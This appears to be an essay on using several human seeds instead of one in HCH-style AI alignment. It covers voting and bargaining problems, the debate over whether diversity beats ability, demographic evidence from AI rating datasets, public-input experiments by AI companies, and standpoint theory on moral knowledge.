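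If all three people share the same blind spots, the success rate stays at 35%. In an intermediate case, each person is blind to 10% of types, with half of those shared by all three and the other half independent. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of types, and the problem is solved about 55% of the time.

These gains depend on where the votes take place. The 75% figure requires the seeds to vote on each of the ten questions before anyone uses the answers. If the designers instead build three separate trees and vote only on the final result, each tree has about a 35% chance of getting all ten questions right, and at least two of the three do so only about 28% of the time. Under the jury theorem, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely when each voter is right less than half the time, as each tree is on a problem this hard.

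At least one of the trees gets everything right about 72% of the time, so separate trees could still be useful if someone could recognise the correct answer. Recognising it is realistic for a mathematical proof but much less so for a forecast. Some trees might also reach the right result by luck, which these figures do not include.

Real people's errors are probably between independent and identical. In the Dutch casino competitions, a second person's guess helped more than a second guess from the same person, but the whole crowd still shared a large error. Whether seeds from different backgrounds would have more independent errors is a separate question.

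In its research agenda, AISI also asks whether pooling several people's ratings would improve alignment, and whether letting raters discuss their preferences first would help. It cites work by Navajas and colleagues (2018) suggesting that discussion can have an outsized effect on a group's accuracy. Discussion makes people's errors less independent, so it helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it spreads.

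Some questions may also need several people because the answer depends on a community's standards. Irving and Askell use the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. In one community the right thing might be to return at least half, and other communities might have different standards. They suggest that experimenters could ask a group of earlier players how much someone should return, something a single seed from outside the community could only guess.

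### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Several seeds can disagree in a way that voting doesn't resolve, even when each person is consistent. Suppose a city should build a tram line only if it can afford the line (p) and enough people will ride it (q). Alice accepts both, Bob accepts only p, and Carol accepts only q.

| | p: affordable | q: enough riders | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
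| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote on p and q separately, both pass two to one, so the city builds the line. If they vote on the conclusion, the line loses two to one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have written about this problem, known as the discursive dilemma.

A committee that never discusses its reasons may not notice the problem, but it is harder to avoid in HCH, which is supposed to split questions like "Should we build it?" into parts like p and q. The designers then have to decide whether to combine people's judgments about the parts or about the whole. They can combine conclusions by giving each person a separate tree, or combine reasons by having all three seeds vote at every leaf of a single tree. The answer can therefore change just because one copy split a question that another would have answered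 directly.

With one seed, the problem doesn't arise in this form. Hugh may be wrong about p or q, but his judgments don't come from majority votes, which can lead a group to accept both and reject what follows from them.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions connected like these, no voting rule can give complete and consistent answers for every consistent set of individual judgments while also counting everyone equally and treating every proposition in the same way. Designers have to give up at least one of these requirements. They can treat propositions differently, by having the group vote on p and q and then deducing the conclusion. They can count people unequally, which in the extreme case means going back to one seed. Or they can let the group leave some questions unanswered.

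If the parts are factual, designers can compare the methods by how often they reach the right conclusion. The table shows this for a case where each person judges p and q correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors.

| Truth | Vote on p and q | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 80% | 70% |
| Only one true | 91% | 93% |
| Both false | 99% | More than 99% |

Voting on the parts rather than the conclusion makes a group noticeably more likely to approve a good tram line, but also slightly more likely to approve a bad one. The difference between the two methods grows when there are more conditions to satisfy, as in the ten-question problem. A designer who worries much more about approving something dangerous than about missing something useful might still prefer voting on conclusions.

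Suppose instead that p is "the city owes the outlying districts a service" and q is "that service is worth a higher tax". Nobody can score these answers. If the seeds vote on the parts, the city gets a tram line that two of the three oppose, based on a chain of reasoning that only Alice accepts. If they vote on the conclusion, the majority gets what it wants, but the group can't explain its decision, because each reason for building the line has majority support.

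### When the seeds still disagree

With more deliberation, people may come to agree on whether the city can afford a tram line, but they may never agree on what it owes to residents of the outlying districts. The designers then need a way to proceed without agreement.

The seeds could take a vote. This is quick and treats them equally, but it ignores how much each person cares. Two people who slightly prefer that the last bus leave earlier can outvote one who would lose a job because of the change.

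Majority preferences can also form a cycle when there are more than two options. Suppose Alice prefers trams to buses and buses to no change. Bob prefers buses to no change and no change to trams. Carol prefers no change to trams and trams to buses. Two of the three then prefer trams to buses, two prefer buses to no change, and two prefer no change to trams. If the group votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, the option it considers last will win. In a tree, the copy who splits the question would choose that order, perhaps without realising that it matters.

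The outcome of bargaining depends on how much people care about each issue. Suppose Alice wants buses to run later and fares to rise to pay for it, while Bob wants neither. Alice values getting her way at 9 on buses and 1 on fares, while Bob values getting his at 1 on buses and 9 on fares. Tossing a coin for each issue would give each of them 5 on average. If Bob gives way on buses and Alice gives way on fares, each gets 9, provided the city can find the money elsewhere.

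This works only if both are honest about what they care about, but Bob could gain by exaggerating how much he cares about buses. The result also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. That fallback can be dangerous when one party can threaten to do something terrible, as in the argument about random dictators. Making "no change" the fallback removes such threats, but it gives the advantage to whoever likes things as they are. Some people will also refuse to trade at all because they think rights shouldn't be exchanged for cheaper fares.

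The tree could instead report the disagreement. Its answer might be that one design would give 400 late-night riders their only way home, while the other would shorten the journeys of 2,000 people at rush hour. The first is better if helping one late-night rider counts for more than helping five rush-hour riders. Alice and Carol think it does, and Bob doesn't. The council can then see what it is choosing, and a small group's objection still reaches the top of the tree.

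Ten independent yes-or-no disagreements about values allow 1,024 combinations, each of which could lead to a different recommendation, so somebody has to decide which ones a report should mention. The number may be manageable if most disagreements have a few common sources. Irving and Askell cite work by Graham and colleagues, who argue that political views differ because people put different weights on a few fundamental moral considerations. If that is right, a tree could ask the council for those weights instead of presenting a thousand options.

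The last possibility is to decline to act. Irving and Askell think inaction is usually a safe fallback for an advanced AI system, because it leaves people roughly where they would be if nobody had built the system. They admit it doesn't always work. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right, even without knowing which is better.

Inaction is most attractive when the alternative might be catastrophic and waiting does little harm. Waiting is harder to justify when the decision is about a late-night bus service, since some people walk home in the dark each month the seeds deliberate. If the system acts only when all three seeds agree, whoever is happiest with the current timetable can keep it indefinitely. The designers could set a deadline, after which the tree reports the disagreement to the council and the council decides.

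## Does demographic variety among the seeds improve judgment?

A second seed helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Choosing seeds who differ in age, sex, race or nationality is one way to look for such people, but demographically different people can still make the same mistake. Alice, Bob and Carol could all leave out the water pipes when they estimate the cost of a tram line because they learned from the same textbook. Bob's twin brother shares nearly all of Bob's demographic traits, but he will know about the pipes if he digs up streets for a living.

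Identity variety means differences in traits such as age and race, while cognitive variety means differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it.

A demographically varied panel could be better than a uniform one because its members share fewer errors. It could also cover more of the values that residents hold. For example, a varied panel may be more likely to include someone who asks about the last bus. Or it could be more legitimate, meaning that residents have better reason to accept its decisions. A panel can have one of these benefits without the others.

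### How a background could change an answer

Identity variety supplies cognitive variety only under certain conditions. Suppose older residents are more likely to know which streets used to flood, so the designers add one older seed, hoping to get this knowledge. Adding this person helps only if flooding matters to the tram line, they lived in the city when those streets flooded, and a question about flooding reaches them.

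*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) draws on earlier work to describe two ways that variety in identity can lead to better answers. The first is that people with different backgrounds may bring different knowledge, skills and problem-solving strategies. These differences matter most when a task is complex or uncertain, or needs knowledge of a particular situation, and may matter very little for routine work.

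The second way variety could help is through conversation. People in a socially similar group tend to overestimate how much knowledge they share, and may keep quiet when they disagree. People in a mixed group expect disagreement, so they prepare better and share more of what they know. This could help a committee that deliberates, but not separate trees that never exchange messages. Unlike people who are only socially similar, copies of Hugh are right to assume that they share background knowledge. But they have read different questions, so a copy could still leave out something the copy above him needs.

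### Can a varied group beat the best individuals?

The best-known argument for cognitive variety comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants to hire 20, and argue that picking 20 at random can be better than taking the 20 highest scorers.

In their simulation, the possible solutions are points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step sizes, such as (1, 4, 11). On a circle of 200 points, this solver might start at point 194 and look one point ahead, at 195. If 195 is no better, the solver looks four ahead, at 198. If 198 is better, the solver moves there and looks eleven ahead, at point 9. The solver stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. In a group, the next solver starts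 from that point, and the group stops when nobody can improve on it.

Hong and Page compared a group of the best individual solvers with a group of randomly chosen ones on circles of 2,000 points. The table gives each group's average score over 50 trials.

| Group size and longest allowed step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, 12 points | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, 12 points | 93.78 | 94.72 |
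| 10 solvers, 20 points | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Picking at random also sacrificed very little ability, since the best individual in one typical run scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Candidates for a seed probably differ in ability by much more, so picking them at random would sacrifice more.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a random group of solvers will beat an equally large group of the best ones if you draw enough solvers. They assumed that solvers never finish at a worse point than they started from, that no solver always finds the best solution, and that whenever one gets stuck at a worse solution, another can improve on it. They also assumed that a single solver is best on average.

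The theorem and simulation are only about cognitive variety. Hong and Page see much merit in the idea that race, gender and age influence how people solve problems, but they don't test it. They also warn that demographically varied groups often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

### Thompson's critique and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem's conclusion adds almost nothing to its assumptions. Her example has six solvers, numbered 1 to 6, with number 1 the best. Group A consists of the solvers picked by 50 rolls of a die, and almost certainly includes all six. Group B consists of the best 50 solvers picked by 10,000 rolls, and is almost certainly 50 copies of number 1.

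By assumption, all six solvers together always find the best solution, and number 1 alone sometimes doesn't. The proof also requires that 50 copies of number 1 do no better than one. Thompson compares the copies to ten identical programs told to paint a house, which all paint the same wall. Group A therefore wins, but this doesn't help an employer, who can't hire 50 copies of an applicant.

She also found a mistake in the theorem as published. Suppose four options are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver gets stuck at either of the middle options, while two others can only move back and forth between those two options. Somebody can always move, which satisfies the formal assumption, but the group never reaches the option worth 3. Requiring every option to have a different value fixes this.

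Thompson's other main objection was that the random groups won because of their randomness rather than their diversity. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity scores, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, and that her objections show little appreciation of how social scientists use mathematics. It does treat her point about randomness as valuable, but *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* rejects that point too.

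Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, explain what went wrong with the diversity scores. The original measure compares two solvers' lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When they built groups to cover as many different steps as possible, these beat the random groups. This answers the objection about randomness well. The objection about copies is harder to dismiss, because the proof does compare a group containing everyone with copies of its best member.

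Grim and colleagues also found limits to the simulation. They reproduced the original result, with random groups winning in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But the values on the original circle are random, so the "best" solvers are mostly lucky, and a solver who does well on one circle is no more likely to do well on the next. Many real problems are smoother. Moving a tram stop by ten metres, for example, usually changes ridership only slightly.

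When neighbouring points had similar enough values, skill carried over from one problem to the next, and groups of the best solvers narrowly beat random groups (0.760 to 0.756 at one setting). Random groups won again when solvers could draw on a wider range of steps. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that models of this kind don't provide reliable evidence about whether and when diversity beats ability. The models also don't cover every kind of task. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf notes a lack of systematic work on the trade-off between diversity and ability in small groups that deliberate about yes-or-no questions.

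### Does a tree of copies fit the theorem?

The theorem's use of many copies of each candidate is less strange in HCH, which can supply thousands. But the theorem also assumes that many copies do no better than one, and this fails in HCH because Hugh's copies can divide the work. The assumption holds only for his blind spots, where every copy gets stuck in the same place.

The theorem also requires that, for any answer short of the best, someone in the group can improve it. A panel of three may have nobody who knows about the water pipes, and then it can't improve its answer. The solvers must also agree on which of two answers is better. Alice and Bob could both recognise a lower cost estimate as more accurate once they see the evidence, but if they disagree about what the city owes its suburbs, Alice may think an answer is better when Bob thinks it is worse.

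Recognising a better answer matters even for factual questions. Suppose there are 100 types of question. Alice can answer 90 of them, and Bob can answer 88 but none of the ten that Alice can't. Carol can answer only 80, but these include the ten that Alice can't. If people can recognise a correct answer, Alice and Bob together can answer only 90 types, while Alice and Carol can answer all 100.

If they can't, and they toss a coin whenever they disagree, Alice and Carol will be right on 85% of types on average, which is worse than Alice alone.

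This supports choosing a second seed for what the first one lacks, at least when others can check the answers, but it doesn't support using demographic traits to find that person. The designers could instead give candidates the same test questions and compare their mistakes.

### Whose disagreement is useful?

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can matter even when a question has a right answer, although AI developers often treat it as noise in such cases. Medical experts can disagree for good reasons about how to label clinical data, and finding security flaws in an AI system takes different kinds of expertise. One evaluator might notice a privacy risk because she knows about another dataset that someone could combine with the system's output. If the evaluators work separately and the majority decides, her warning looks like an error.

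Disagreement also gives people a reason to defend their views, so each side looks for evidence and examines the other side's case. Even when it doesn't settle the question, it is a reason for everyone to be less confident. Suppose Alice expects 30,000 riders a day and Bob, who has the same data, expects 15,000. The city should then trust both forecasts less, but it wouldn't know to do so if Alice alone had seeded the tree.

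Fazelpour and Fleisher think only some dissenting views are worth preserving, and that demographic membership isn't enough to identify them. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people can gain a critical understanding of their social circumstances by working on shared problems with others. Someone who belongs to a marginalised group may never have done this, so adding more people from the group could leave a blind spot in place while giving developers false confidence that they had dealt with it.

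They recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups. For the last bus, that might mean an organiser who has spent years collecting night workers' complaints, instead of whichever night worker is available. The organiser probably knows more about the problem, but may also hold stronger or less typical views than the people they represent. The organiser is therefore a better source of questions than of representative opinions.

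They also suggest asking people for reasons as well as verdicts, which suits a tree. If Carol explains that the last bus leaves 20 minutes before the hospital shift ends, a copy of Alice can check the timetable. If Carol only votes against the design, Alice may treat her vote as a matter of taste. The paper bases its case for all this on philosophy and earlier studies of groups, and doesn't include an experiment with AI developers.

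### How much do demographic traits explain?

Ratings of AI outputs provide more direct evidence about how closely judgments follow demographic traits. DICES (2023) and PRISM (2024) are two well-known collections of such ratings for chatbot conversations. In one version of DICES, 119 people in the US and India rated 990 conversations, with an average of 52 raters per conversation. PRISM has about 1,300 raters from many countries, but each rated their own conversations, so it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects the rater or the conversation.

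Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that recorded raters' demographic traits as well as where they came from, and found only eight. They estimated how strict each rater was, after adjusting for differences between the items, and then measured how much of the variation in strictness the raters' traits explained.

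Accounting for raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance in strictness between raters by 5.25% on average. Grouping raters by cultural zone, a set of countries with similar values in international surveys, reduced it by 5.08%. Each significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. So these traits matter, but about 95% of the variance remains among people with the same recorded traits.

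An average like this can hide sharp disagreement about particular items, because two groups can be equally strict overall but object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive, meaning that people from some cultural background considered them unsafe but a rating process that ignored culture would probably label them safe. This is the best evidence here that a more varied panel covers more values, and it supports variety across cultures more than variety within one city.

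Other studies also find small effects. In *PluriHarms* (2026), ten of 13 demographic and psychological traits significantly predicted how harmful people thought a prompt was, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Both figures are shares of all the variation in ratings, most of which came from differences between prompts, so they are not directly comparable with the 5.25%.

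Groups of raters can differ a lot even when demographics explain little of the variance in their ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which studies tweets rather than AI outputs, reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in whether raters called them sexist. Yet the odds of a Black rater calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white rater. The strength of the demographic signal also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak signal in DICES, but stronger ones in ratings of toxicity, politeness and conversations between doctors and patients.

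In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could use people's traits to predict their individual ratings. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings of safety, offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment from 2,614 raters, 104 of them from DICES. They trained the model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and the rater's ID number.

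The demographic traits helped a little when the model had already seen other ratings by the same person, but the person's ID number helped much more, and adding the traits to it made no substantial difference. For people the model had never seen, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the small gains from traits came mainly from raters with a unique combination of them, which the model could use like an ID number.

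This doesn't prove that traits have no effect. Groups may differ slightly on average even if the difference is of little use for predicting one person's answer. But designers choose seeds individually, so they need to predict individual answers. Saakyan and colleagues defend demographic categories partly because collecting information about every rater's values is costly. That is a good reason when a project needs thousands of raters, but designers who need five seeds can ask each candidate what they think.

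None of these studies shows that demographic variety reduces shared errors. They measure disagreement about harm, offence and similar matters, usually without a correct answer to check the judgments against. How much two groups disagree about a factual question does not show how accurate either group is.

### One person cannot represent a group's disagreements

Copying one member of each demographic group would probably capture little of the variation in a city's values. If the 5.25% figure applied to the city's residents, two people with the same recorded traits would typically differ in strictness about 97% as much as two people chosen at random.

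Suppose 60% of night workers want a later bus and 40% would rather have lower fares. A panel with one night worker, chosen at random, has a 40% chance of getting someone from the minority. Either way, the tree will treat that person's view as what night workers want, and a million copies of the person won't reveal the split. With three night workers, there is a 72% chance of hearing both views, and with five, about 91%.

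Narrower groups don't solve this. The toxicity dataset in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* contains 2,535 combinations of traits. A panel with one seed for each would be enormous, and each seed would still be only one of the people who fit the description.

A careful seed could report that other night workers disagree, but that report would be a guess. Designers might also ask a model to imitate the missing people. Saakyan and colleagues found that current language models can't reliably stand in for raters from different cultural backgrounds, but can help identify the items on which those raters are likely to disagree. Within a tree, a model could therefore help flag when to stop and ask real people.

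### Asking the public

Some AI companies have asked larger groups what their systems should do. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, published in 2023, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the widely supported proposals into principles, which overlapped by about half with its own, and trained a model to follow them. On a standard test, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it performed about as well in mathematics and language.

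In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study, more than 1,000 people from around the world compared possible responses from a model. Their preferences mostly agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The company changed parts of the document in response to the disagreements.

These exercises show that public input can change a developer's rules and, in Anthropic's case, a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence of legitimacy, because the companies chose the participants and the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Participants had a say, but not the authority of voters who can remove a council. The number of participants also doesn't show whether the wider public would accept the results.

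Looking for consensus can also hide the disagreements that a varied panel was supposed to reveal. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise many participatory methods for seeking judgments that different groups share while giving people little chance to argue with each other. For example, nearly everyone in a city might agree that its trams should be safe and affordable. A process that kept only such statements would leave out disagreements about the last bus, and the seed would have to decide about it without guidance from the residents.

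## What do standpoint theorists claim about moral knowledge?

Asking residents what they want works best if they can already say what is wrong with their situation. Standpoint theorists think that being able to say this is often the hard part. Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s. Milanovich (2025) notes in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* that early versions followed a broadly Marxist model, with sex in place of class. Alison Wylie later set the theory out as several separate claims.

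Standpoint theorists claim that what people can know depends partly on their social position, which includes their class, sex, race and occupation. They use "standpoint" to mean a critical understanding of such a position, which people have to work to gain, usually together. They also claim that some positions low in a social hierarchy give people an advantage in understanding certain subjects, above all the hierarchy itself.

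These claims are about knowledge of society and aren't a theory of ethics. They matter for moral knowledge because judging whether an arrangement is unjust requires knowing what it does to people and recognising that as a wrong.

### What daily life makes people notice

Milanovich's examples of social positions include working at night and regularly using public transport. Night workers face many of the same obstacles no matter who employs them. Life for someone who sleeps by day is much the same in Seattle as in Kansas City, partly because few coffee shops in either city are open at midnight. Regular passengers learn things about a city that drivers never need to know.

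Milanovich also discusses a case from the philosopher Briana Toole. Elsabeth and Janie have classes on the top floors of a college tower in Manhattan. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair, so she has to wait for the lift and then for someone to open the classroom door, which has no automatic button. When the college runs a survey on accessibility, she lists specific things it could fix. Janie, who has never had to plan a route through the building, honestly answers that she doesn't know of any problem and that things seem fine to her.

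A social position is different from a demographic trait. If Elsabeth hired a full-time assistant who dealt with the same doors every day, the assistant's position would gradually become more like hers. When Smith wrote in the early 1970s about a women's perspective that sociology had missed, she meant what women knew because of how society then divided work between the sexes. Milanovich points out that the same phrase would refer to something different today. If a position consists of what someone deals with every day, age, sex and ethnicity are only a rough guide to it, which may be one reason they explained so little of how strictly people rated harmful material.

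The claim that position shapes knowledge is modest on its own. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, compares it to mechanics knowing more about cars and French people knowing more about French culture. Standpoint theorists make a more specific claim about oppression.

### What people have to work out together

For Wylie, a standpoint is an awareness of how one's social position affects what one knows. She rejects automatic privilege, the idea that oppressed people know better simply because of their social position. Tilton calls that idea implausible because it doesn't explain how the position produces the knowledge, and it can't account for oppressed people who sincerely accept the beliefs that others use to justify mistreating them.

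Elsabeth's survey answers came directly from her daily experience, so Milanovich doesn't count them as a standpoint. She might develop one with other people by asking what kind of problem she has. The problem could be a few missing buttons, the college's priorities, or the kerbs and buses of the whole city. She might come to see the shame she feels about her body as the product of other people's norms, and notice that many trans people need safe and accessible toilets for their own reasons and that they could campaign together. Some of this is moral work, because calling something a problem tells other people they ought to care about it.

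Feminists called meetings of this kind consciousness-raising. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, compares them to the training that makes someone an expert. A woman may notice sexism because she is its target, but she needs more than that experience to see how sexism affects whether colleagues believe her, or which research questions her field considers worth asking.

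Liam Kofi Bright thinks this requirement is harmful. He suspects that "achieving" a standpoint often means coming to agree with people with humanities PhDs. He proposes that a group's standpoint is whatever view would win a majority vote among its members, and he uses Condorcet's jury theorem to argue that this view is likely to be a good guide. Milanovich replies that misinformation, nationalist propaganda and advertising reach oppressed people too, and that a leader who must represent the majority's view couldn't challenge any of it.

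The theorem helps Bright less than he needs, because most voters can be wrong together when their society teaches them the same false belief. But his worry about who decides what counts as an achievement is serious. Flanigan (2022), in *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*, imagines a woman who can't find a reliable babysitter and wishes politicians would talk less about subsidising nurseries and more about helping mothers stay at home. A standpoint theorist might say she has absorbed her community's expectations of women, but she might also simply know what she wants. Flanigan says a listener can't tell which, and a listener who already favours nurseries will be tempted to assume the woman hasn't thought critically enough.

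### Naming sexual harassment

Carmita Wood was an administrator at Cornell University. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses her story in *Epistemic Injustice*, quoting Susan Brownmiller's account, and Vanello (2025) also discusses it in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*. An eminent scientist would brush against Wood's breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started taking the stairs. She developed back and neck pains, and her thumb went numb. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit after eight years.

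When Wood applied for unemployment insurance, the claims investigator asked why she had left her job. She was ashamed and embarrassed, and couldn't describe what had happened. Pressed to put something on the form, she said her reasons were personal, and she didn't get the benefits.

Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice. Wood couldn't properly understand or explain the wrong she suffered, because her society had no concept for it. *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege* connects such gaps to power. Hartsock had written that the powerful "structure" the world, and Fricker takes this to mean that they have an unfair advantage in shaping how everyone understands it. The people who supply most of a society's concepts may not notice that one is missing if they have never had to avoid a lift, as Wood did.

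Vanello, drawing on Fricker and others, describes how a group can fill the gap. People who have had similar experiences meet, describe what happened, and try to explain why they felt as they did. They begin to notice similarities among the events as well as among the feelings, and they name the pattern. Anyone can then learn the concept, including people who have never experienced harassment, and a claims investigator can record it on a form.

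Wood already knew most of the facts: who had touched her, where, and what she had done to avoid him. The concept of sexual harassment adds an understanding of what those facts amount to. Vanello illustrates the difference with someone who gets angry at a remark. The anger is justified only if the remark was offensive, and a person could hear every word and still misjudge that. Likewise, someone could have watched every incident in the laboratory and taken them for clumsy flirting.

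It is less clear what Wood herself failed to know. Vanello thinks Wood may not have been in a position to say even that the man had wronged her. But she may have been quite sure of it and lacked only a description that an official would accept. Shame could also explain her silence. If she was sure, the concept mainly helped other people see a wrong that she already knew about.

### Why people lower down might see more

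Toole uses work on disagreement to make the claimed advantage more precise. Two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads might get different answers, $43 and $45. If they have the same information and are equally good at arithmetic, they are peers, and neither can dismiss the other's answer. A person has an advantage if she has more evidence or reasons better with it. Toole argues that being oppressed can give people both kinds of advantage on questions about oppression.

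Some of the evidence comes from being pushed into a role that doesn't fit. Tilton points out that societies push men into masculinity as well as women into femininity. But people are less likely to get comfortable in a role that demeans them, so they are more likely to notice the pushing and to realize that the arrangement was made by people and could be different. People in demeaning roles can also compare what others say about them with what they know. Collins writes about "controlling images" of Black women, such as the mammy and the welfare recipient, which a Black woman can check against herself, her sister and her neighbours.

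People with little power also need to understand those who have it. Someone who cleans a family's house has to learn what the family expects and what it thinks of her. The family can get by knowing little about her, and what it sees may mislead it. Collins notes that Black people sometimes benefit from acting as a stereotype predicts, because it lets them fade into the background. She describes Black women as "outsiders within", who get a close view of a world that doesn't fully accept them.

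People who benefit from an arrangement have less reason to look into it, and may have reasons not to. Charles Mills called one form of this ignorance "white ignorance", and argued that white people actively protect it because the truth would harm their interests. Hartsock wrote that the rulers' view of society is "both partial and perverse". The people at the bottom stand to gain from exposing whatever keeps them there.

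Harding concluded that some research should start from the lives of marginalised people. She asks, for example, whether it is because of nature or culture that so many women work a "double day" of paid work followed by housework, a question that a man who comes home to a cooked dinner has little reason to ask.

These are tendencies, and each can fail. Oppressed people may have strong reasons to avoid thinking about their treatment, or may believe what others say about them. Theorists usually limit the advantage to knowledge of how oppression works, though Tilton thinks nobody can tell in advance exactly how far it extends. Knowing that a rule harms you doesn't tell you which replacement would be fair to everyone. Flanigan observes that judges often keep victims of violence off juries in assault and murder trials. Such a victim may understand assault better than anyone else in the courtroom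 but still be the wrong person to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

### How Britain turned against slavery

Elizabeth Anderson's lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) uses Britain's abolition of slavery to study how a society corrects a moral belief that suits its most powerful members. People who benefit from a practice tend to reason about it in their own favour, and discussion among themselves won't help much if they all share this bias. Anderson argues that correcting such a belief usually takes contention, in which people press moral claims in ways others find hard to ignore.

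Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in Britain in 1789. About 390,000 people there signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled in 1831, and in 1833 Parliament passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire.

Some of what the public learned was factual, such as the conditions on slave ships that Equiano described. But slave traders knew those conditions better than nearly any of the petitioners, and many traders still thought the trade was acceptable. They failed to recognise that the people on board had claims against them. An enslaved person who writes a book or joins a revolt is making such a claim, and others then find it harder to keep believing they owe that person nothing.

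A change of belief isn't necessarily a gain in knowledge, as with the Mormon Church and polygamy. Historians have long debated how much economic interests helped end British slavery. Anderson looks at how the belief changed. If the process reduced a known bias, such as slave owners judging their own case, we have some reason to trust the result, even without a separate test of moral truth. She also treats emancipation as an "experiment in living", John Stuart Mill's phrase for learning what a way of life is like by trying it.

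The bias didn't disappear. Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

Most of the petitioners had never been enslaved. They came to see that slavery was wrong partly because people who had been enslaved told them about it, which suggests that people can gain this kind of moral knowledge from others without sharing their experience.

### What can outsiders learn?

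Lidal Dror discusses this question in *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* (2022). In his main example, as Vanello describes it, Jane is a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows every fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States, including every moral fact. She has never been a Black woman facing discrimination, and Dror grants that she can't know how it feels. But he denies that this makes her understand how racism works less well. What makes oppression wrong is largely how people are treated, for instance unequally or with less freedom, and outsiders can study that too.

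Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more, because they have more relevant experience and more reason to pay attention. He denies that their position gives them much knowledge that others couldn't in principle gain. He concludes that people who aren't oppressed are often to blame for their ignorance, since they could have done something about it.

The example supports only a limited conclusion, because Jane has all the moral facts from the start and her case can't show how she would have discovered them. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, an expert on Cornell could have studied its staff records for years and found only that Carmita Wood had left for personal reasons.

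Vanello thinks that what Jane lacks is itself partly moral. After the harassment, Wood had to make sense of her life as that of someone who had been harassed. Vanello argues that the pain of doing so is part of what makes harassment wrong, so someone who has been through it understands part of the wrong in a way others can't fully share. He compares Holocaust survivors with historians. The historians may know far more about how the Holocaust came about, but we wouldn't accept their lectures in place of the survivors' testimony.

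He doesn't claim that victims understand better overall, and he accepts that others can come closer by listening and imagining. Not every victim can explain what they know. Uma Narayan gives emotion a larger role, holding that the emotional responses of oppressed people partly constitute their knowledge. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) ask whether oppression brings an affective (emotional) advantage as well as an advantage in knowledge.

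Jane can know that harassment is wrong without first-hand experience of it, but she might need that experience to judge how bad it is compared with other wrongs. Similarly, a council member who has only heard that the walk home from a night shift is frightening may believe it completely and still give it too little weight. If Vanello is right, we should expect this sort of mistake, but his argument doesn't show how large it would be or how far testimony could correct it.

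Tilton argues against the view that people in dominant positions can't escape their ignorance of other people's oppression. The view follows from two claims she finds in the literature, that only people in an oppressed position can achieve the matching standpoint and that people without the standpoint will always be missing something important. Sharon Crasnow says explicitly that being in the position is necessary for achieving the standpoint. Collins wrote that Black women's angle of vision is "unavailable to others", though she also came to see the claim that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought as separatist.

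Harding and Tilton both deny that the position is necessary. Gaile Pohlhaus supports them by arguing that if women can understand the oppression of other women whose lives are very unlike their own, being a man shouldn't rule out understanding it either. This doesn't quite follow, since women with very different lives may still share something that men lack.

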